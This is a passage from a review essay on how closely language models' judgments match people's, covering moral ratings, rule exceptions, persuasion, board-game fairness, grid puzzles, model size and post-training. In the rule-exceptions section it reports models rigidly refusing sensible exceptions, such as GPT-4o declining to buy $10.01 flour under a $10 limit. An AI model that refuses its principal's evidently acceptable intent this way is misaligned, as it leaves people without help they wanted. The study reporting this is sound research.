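The rewording made people's average rating cross zero in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Across all 30, it shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by much less.

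| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur did no better than the Llama model it was built from, so training on ten million human choices evidently helped little with this kind of judgment.

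The fall in the correlations makes the change look bigger than it was, because the original test was easy. Every original scenario was clearly good or bad, and people's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rule that gave each good deed +4 and each bad one −4 would have had a correlation of 0.99 with those averages, matching the best models' correlations. Many of the reworded scenarios fall in the middle of the scale, where a model has to make finer distinctions to get a high correlation. So the models' near-perfect scores on the originals did not show that they judged degrees of wrongness as people do.

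Even so, the models still did poorly, since the shifts in rating don't depend on the correlation, and GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the mosquito is hard to defend. Disagreement among people can't explain much of the result either. Individual ratings of the reworded scenarios varied more, typically with a standard deviation of a little over 2 points. But with nearly 190 people in each group, chance would move an average by only about 0.16 points, while the averages ranged from −1.87 to 3.01.

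Some of the new scenarios are strange, such as the one in which Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, but others are more ordinary than the originals. Killing rats, for example, is more common than killing stray cats. In one pair, Person X takes a shortcut during a marathon in order to win, and in the reworded version Person X simply runs on the course in order to win. People mildly approved of running on the course, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9, slightly worse than cheating. Running a marathon is familiar, so the problem here is that the sentence closely resembles one about cheating, much as the altered riddles resembled famous ones.

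Schröder and colleagues also explain the result this way, arguing that models generalize to similar strings of words rather than similar meanings. Testing models on entirely new moral scenarios, as clearly worded as the originals and just as far from neutral, would show whether they do better without a familiar sentence to mislead them. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may well account for the mosquito.

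### Exceptions to a rule

In one scenario from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026), a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the shop's flour costs $10.01. In the study, 92.3% of people said they would buy it. GPT-4o refused, even when the researchers asked it to judge by consequences, on the grounds that the friend might feel the instruction hadn't been respected.

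The study had ten scenarios, each with a rule and six levels of violation. In the flour scenario, the levels were prices from $25 down to $10.01. Each of 303 people saw every scenario once, at a random level, and said whether to make an exception to the rule. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including the reasoning model o1. OpenAI's models refused exceptions significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

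People's answers depended on how serious the violation was. When a customer lived 15 miles outside the delivery area, 90.6% of people refused to deliver, but only 40.4% did when the customer was 0.01 miles outside it. A model that always refuses would therefore be 9 percentage points from people in the first case and 60 in the second. The gap widens as the violation becomes less serious, even though both deliveries are equally familiar.

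The gap also widens partly because of how the researchers ordered the levels. People's refusals did not fall perfectly in the planned order, so the researchers rearranged the levels afterward so that they did. This doesn't affect the comparisons at each level, but it guarantees that a model that always refuses will differ more from people as the levels rise.

A gap can also appear when the model chooses the more popular answer. In another scenario, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) would accept the return. A model that accepted it every time would agree with the majority, but its refusal rate would be 27 points lower than people's. The researchers ran most of the models at a temperature of zero, which makes it more likely that a model gives the same answer every time.

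They tried several ways of bringing the models closer to people. Telling the models to follow an ethical theory did little, because they used each theory to justify keeping to the rule. A chain of thought reduced GPT-4o-mini's average distance from people by only 4.7 points, from 45.3 to 40.6. Further training worked much better, whether on people's yes-or-no answers alone or on the explanations that came with them.

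| Average distance from people's refusal rate (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes or no | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o more than bare answers did, even though it saw only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. After training, it nearly always bought the flour, with comments such as "It's only a penny more". Bare answers worked slightly better for Gemini. The figures for GPT-4o come from different selections of scenarios, so small differences between them mean little.

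The bottom row matters most here because those models were trained on one scenario and tested on others. GPT-4o kept about 70% of its improvement, and Gemini lost none. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to say yes more often and concluded that they hadn't. Training could therefore improve these models' poor fit on new scenarios, just as training on program-computed answers improved Llama's fit on new sports stories. But every scenario had a rule, a violation and a yes-or-no question, so the models only had to apply a way of treating rules from one setting to another.

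A model that responds more like people isn't always better, either. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues point out that following rules strictly may be preferable where an exception would have legal consequences.

### A gap without a series

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured agreement between models and people but did not sort its cases by novelty. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

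They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Half the replies had succeeded, so e is 0.5 however often the model's answer is yes. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means the models agreed with the posters on 54% to 59% of replies, compared with 50% by chance.

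This gap is large, but it doesn't show whether the gap grows as scenarios become less familiar. The posts are everyday arguments from a public website, in a collection that dates from 2016, so most of the models were probably trained on these posts or very similar ones. If the study had used only bizarre opinions, readers might have mistaken the same kappa for evidence that models fail on unfamiliar material.

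The figure may also reflect how hard the task is. Whether a reply changes someone's mind depends on that person, and posters may leave a good reply unmarked because they never read it. Another human reader might not do much better than GPT-5.5, but without that comparison we don't know how often human readers would agree with the posters.

Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. This finding seems to concern novelty, but a reply can introduce new words without being unfamiliar to a model. For example, an argument about rent control that brings up the history of Vienna is new only to that conversation. To test whether the gap widens as arguments become less familiar, a researcher could sort the replies by how rare their arguments are and calculate kappa for each group.

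### Why averages are easier to predict

GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments about as well as human forecasters, but much newer models could barely tell which reply had changed someone's mind. These findings are compatible because the two tasks are different.

Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions. Suppose people rate two acts 1 and 3, and a model rates them 3 and 1. The model is wrong about both acts, but its average rating is the same as people's. Chen and colleagues' data contain a real example. Both people and models were more often persuaded by longer replies and by replies with links, so a study of what makes replies persuasive in general would have found considerable agreement between them.

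Experiments also compare two conditions, which removes another kind of error. Let h₁ and h₀ be people's average answers with and without a message, and suppose the model's averages are too high by the same amount b in both. Its predicted effect is then

(h₁ + b) − (h₀ + b) = h₁ − h₀

and the error disappears. This helps only if the model responds properly to whatever differs between the conditions. Schröder and colleagues also compared pairs, but there the whole difference lay in a word or two that the models mostly ignored.

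The range of cases also affects the results. A collection of 70 experiments on different subjects probably includes some treatments that obviously work and others that obviously don't, and telling those apart is enough for a respectable correlation. Similarly, sorting good deeds from bad ones was enough for a correlation of 0.99 on the original moral scenarios. Chen and colleagues removed the easy differences between topics by taking both replies in a pair from the same discussion.

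Even a model that gets each question's average right may miss how people's answers vary. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models and about 250 people what amount would be reasonable for each of 25 things that matter in law, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models came fairly close to people's average answers, but the models' answers varied far less than people's, and the models sometimes treated a question of judgment as if it had a fixed answer. Such a model might help a lawyer estimate what a typical juror would say, but it would be much less help in predicting whether twelve jurors would agree.

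## Testing larger models and reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that developers have since replaced. The study with the dirty dishes used GPT-3, and the one with the sports stories used a model from 2024. Newer models are often larger, get more training after learning to predict text, and reason at length before answering. Any of these changes could bring a model's answers closer to people's or move them further away.

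### Judging a board game before playing it

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins and colleagues asked people and models about 121 board games related to tic-tac-toe, most of them previously unpublished. In one, a player needs seven in a row on a 10×10 board. In another, the second player places two pieces on the first turn. More than 450 people took part. About 20 of them answered each question about each game after reading a description, without playing it. Each model also answered 20 times.

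One question was how fair the game is. People estimated the chance of a draw, d, and the chance that the first player wins if there is no draw, w. The researchers combined the two into an expected payoff for the first player:

payoff = (1 − d)(2w − 1)

A payoff of 1 means the first player is sure to win, −1 means the first player is sure to lose, and 0 means the sides are even. For example, someone who expects a draw half the time and gives the first player a 60% chance of winning the other games would estimate the payoff at 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. In the other question, people rated how fun the game is from 0 to 100, defining fun as they liked.

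A game's correct payoff is the one that results if both sides play perfectly. The researchers found it for 78 of the games, either mathematically or by having a search program play each game 50 times and keeping those that always ended the same way.

| | R² with optimal play | Average distance from optimal play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, with chain of thought | 0.38 | 0.42 |
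| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Models that answered directly gave payoffs closer to one another's than to people's, even when different companies had built the models. A chain of thought brought their answers somewhat closer to people's. Reasoning models generally came closer still, and the best approached the human agreement ceiling, an R² of 0.82. But GPT-5 matched people less well than o3 did, even though GPT-5 was closer to optimal play. Collins and colleagues report the fit to people in charts rather than tables.

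### How a better answer can be a worse match

People's payoffs have an R² of 0.62 with optimal play on those 78 games. Because R² is the same in both directions, a model that always gave the optimal payoff would also have an R² of 0.62 with people. People agree with one another much more than that, at least across the full set of games. A model whose R² with people had risen above 0.62 would fall back to 0.62 if it went on to judge every game perfectly.

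Two very simple games show how the gap between a model and people can widen even when the model makes no mistakes. On a strip of five cells where two in a row wins, the first player can take the middle cell and then has two ways to win, only one of which the opponent can block. GPT-5 correctly put the payoff at 1, but people's average was 0.61. The same plan works on a 5×5 board, where GPT-5 again answered 1 and people's average was 0.99. The gap was 0.39 on the strip and 0.01 on the square board, entirely because some people missed a winning plan. The strip is arguably the odder board, so a novelty series built from these two games would show the gap widening as the games became less familiar.

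In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins and colleagues proposed that newcomers judge a game by imagining quick, plausible play without looking far ahead, and they wrote a program that does this. o3's payoffs were close to that program's, while GPT-5's were close to those of a program that searches much more deeply. This fits the idea that GPT-5 departed from people by looking further ahead than they do, though it doesn't prove that either model was simulating play.

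The question told people and models to assume that both players would play "reasonably", and that word may explain part of the drop. When the researchers changed it to "optimally", every model they tested matched people less well, and o3 came about as close to optimal play as GPT-5. GPT-5's closeness to optimal play barely changed, perhaps because its answers were already based on near-perfect players. Asking GPT-5 about a game between two beginners would help to show whether it can't judge as people do or interpreted the question differently.

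The same split between accuracy and fit appeared in the comparison of 46 models on everyday cause and effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost points for good answers when its answers were scored against a program.

Judgments of fun followed a less regular pattern. Models' direct answers matched people's judgments poorly. Models that reasoned first mostly did better, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer to people. Fun has no computable correct answer, so greater correctness can't explain these differences. The models may have based their judgments on different considerations. Whether the game was balanced came up in 48% of Llama-3.1-70B's chains of thought and 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

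### Did the fit fall as the games got stranger?

The number of features that separate a game from tic-tac-toe could serve as a rough measure of how novel it is, but Collins and colleagues used it only to study how long models reasoned, and models did not reason longer as the number rose. They reported how closely models matched people by type of game instead. Even o3, which matched people best overall, did so unevenly across types, for example on infinite and rectangular boards.

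The study doesn't show whether models fit people less well as games become less familiar, although its data could be used to find out. A researcher could group the games by the number of changed features, measure each model's distance from people in each group, and subtract the distance between two halves of the participants. For the 78 games with a known answer, the researcher could also check whether people or the model had moved away from it.

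Novelty might matter because some models often compare a game with a known one in their written reasoning, and such comparisons should become less useful as a game gets further from any famous one. The researchers had o3 label the reasoning of three other models. In estimating payoffs, DeepSeek-R1 compared the game with a known one in 77% of its answers and played out a sequence of moves in only 15%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83% and 44%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a game that requires nine in a row on a 10×10 board, for instance, mentioned that expert games of Gomoku often end in draws. Still, people may make such comparisons too, and a model's written reasoning may leave out steps that affected its answer.

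In a small extension, the researchers tested models on variants of Reversi, Hex and Yavalath, and on a cooperative tic-tac-toe in which the players win or lose together. The judgments of reasoning and non-reasoning models differed most for the cooperative game. No people judged these games, so we can't tell which group's judgments were closer to human ones.

### Comparing wrong answers to grid puzzles

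In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined whether models and people make the same mistake when both get a problem wrong. They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common human error that the researchers could explain was to make the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

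To find the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle. A language model proposed small edits to it, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong answer that a person or model had given. This method explained about half of the human errors they analyzed and between 52% and 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

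The data came from more than 1,700 people, who were right 59.9% of the time on a single attempt, and from two reasoning models, one of them run at three levels of effort.

| | Accuracy | How much shorter the edited programs were than a control group | Share of explained errors that relied on the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
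| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |

Like the models, people tended to use rules that were too simple, some of which fitted only part of the evidence. The most common error for both was relying on the wrong feature, such as an object's position. This accounted for 45.2% of people's explained errors, though on a larger set of puzzles than the one in the table.

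The more accurate models made errors that were harder to tell apart from people's. The researchers trained three classifiers to predict whether an error was human, based on which operations the edited program had gained or lost. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 for the two more accurate configurations in the table, which was not reliably better than chance.

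This seems to conflict with the result for board games, where the most accurate model became less like people. But the classifiers had fewer errors to learn from when a model was accurate, and a tally of operations describes a mistake only coarsely. The models also failed on different puzzles from people, and a model that makes human-looking mistakes on puzzles that people find easy still fits human answers poorly. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82.

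LeGris and colleagues did not sort the puzzles by novelty. The puzzles are also public, as are human-written programs that solve the 400 given to the models, so the models had probably seen similar material.

### Rising scores on the grid puzzles

Accuracy on these puzzles has risen sharply since developers began training models to reason. LeGris and colleagues point out that the most capable models now come close to a perfect score.

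A failure by GPT-3 or GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that today's models would fail the same task. But the scores measure how often models answer correctly, not how closely their reasoning matches people's. Two solvers can produce the same correct grid using different rules, and many of the questions in earlier sections, such as how responsible Ben is for the escaped otter, have no correct answer. To compare how people and models reason, a researcher could give both another grid on which those rules lead to different answers.

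### Larger models match people better, but slowly

The broadest evidence on size comes from the CogGym collection, in which Wu and colleagues gave 50 models from 2024 to 2026 the questions from 258 psychology experiments. Among models with published sizes, those with more parameters, the values a model learns in training, tended to match people's average answers more closely (r = 0.81 for text-only experiments). When the researchers accounted for size, newer models were significantly closer to people on video, but not on text or images.

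The improvement is modest in absolute terms. Llama-3.1-70B, the model from the sports stories, had an average R² of 0.48 on the text experiments. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.59, compared with a human reference of 0.93. GPT-5.2, at 0.51, did no better than the older GPT-4o, at 0.52. Rerunning the sports stories with a stronger model would probably narrow the gap but not close it, although an average over so many experiments is a poor predictor of any single result.

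In one experiment, an unknown program has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41. Only two of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. People may have been hedging between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". The researchers picked this case because the models did badly on it, so it isn't typical. It does show that a model can follow a sensible rule and still give answers that differ from most people's.

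Wu and colleagues looked for signs that models match people less well because they outperform them, and found none. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73% of the time and people 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini matched people better in experiments where it did better relative to them (r = 0.72). This is compatible with the board game results. A model that is less accurate than people will usually become more like them as it improves, but o3 and GPT-5 were already more accurate than people at estimating payoffs in the board games.

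Moral choices show a similar slow gain. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a famous online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. For each model, Takemoto measured how much nine factors, such as age and species, affected its choices. The distance D between these nine effects and the human ones shrank with model size S:

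D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained half of the variation between models. Some of the sizes are estimates because the companies don't publish them.

Hu and colleagues also found a steady gain with model size across their 20 datasets, and two narrower studies had mostly similar results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with national surveys, and all but one size fitted the trend. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that larger models' judgments of word similarity were closer to people's.

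None of these studies sorted its questions by familiarity. They show that larger models fit human reasoning better on average, but the improvement could come mainly from familiar questions, which would widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

### Training a model to be useful

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size. Researchers can isolate the effect of training by comparing a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with a version of the same size that developers trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

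*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Centaur, uses a new collection of experiments covering 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. It measures how much probability each model gave to each person's actual response. Further training almost always made the predictions worse. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training on instructions and 0.14 for training on reasoning. The predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning.

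Extra training can make a model too sure of a single answer, but that doesn't fully explain the mismatch with people's answers. Further analysis showed that the model's most likely answer matched people's less often than before the extra training, which overconfidence alone would not cause.

In the Qwen family, the harm from instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The gap between base and trained models therefore widened across generations, but this doesn't show whether it widens as scenarios become less familiar. The trained models didn't necessarily get worse, since they could have improved more slowly than the base models.

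Hu and colleagues instead found that, among models with more than about 10 billion parameters, the instruction-trained versions predicted people better than the base models. The two studies got answers from the models differently. Binz and colleagues had every model continue a transcript of an experiment, which is close to what a base model learns to do. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the instruction-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. A model can forecast those percentages well without giving humanlike answers itself.

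Hu and colleagues also found that instruction training helped most when people agreed. When nearly everyone gave the same answer, the training raised the score by up to 40 points out of 100. The benefit shrank as answers became more varied and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy. On the most divisive questions, the base models did better.

This could mislead anyone testing the claim about familiarity. If people disagree more about stranger scenarios, a model trained on instructions may match them less well on those scenarios simply because it handles disagreement badly. Testing the base model on the same scenarios would help show whether this is happening.

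Further training doesn't always make a model match people less closely. Centaur, a Llama model trained further on human choices, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. But in both CogGym and Hu and colleagues' collection, Centaur matched people less closely than the instruction-trained version of the same Llama model. Its gains may depend partly on being given each person's earlier choices.

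### Giving a model more time to reason

A researcher can change how much a model reasons without changing its size or training. Collins and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 on the board games at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort changed how close the models came to optimal play but made little difference to how well they matched people overall.

Individual answers could still change a lot with reasoning effort. In one game on a 5×5 board, players need three in a row, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. People estimated the payoff at 0.12 on average. GPT-5 answered −0.63 at low effort, −0.21 at medium effort and 1 at high effort, moving toward the human average and then well past it. The confidence intervals for high effort all have zero width, even around values such as 0.86. This suggests that GPT-5 answered each game only once at that setting, so its answer of 1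 may be less certain than it looks.

Hu and colleagues found little benefit from additional reasoning. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 27.8 to 29.0, while letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. In Takemoto's dilemmas, reasoning models were closer to people than other models were, but this advantage shrank as model size increased.

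One explanation is that reasoning helps a model match people's answers when those answers depend on something the model would otherwise fail to work out, such as which player can force a win. It would help less on an opinion survey. Once a model can work out more than people do, extra reasoning may move its answers away from theirs.

More reasoning can make a model less accurate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks where people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one task, models saw 15 made-up words that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new word did too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. On a smaller set of these problems, o1-preview, which always reasons first, scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. These models are old,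 and the study measured accuracy rather than fit to human answers. But the rules were invented for the test, so the material was unfamiliar, and reasoning lowered the models' accuracy in this test, as deliberation does for people on this kind of task.

Researchers have also asked whether models and people find the same problems hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* found that, when choosing between explanations, three models wrote more on the problems that took people more effort, and that the models and people tended to make similar errors. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing a model's reasoning budget has no systematic effect on how well its effort tracks people's. In the games study, however, the length of a model's reasoning was not strongly related to how far its answer was from people's.
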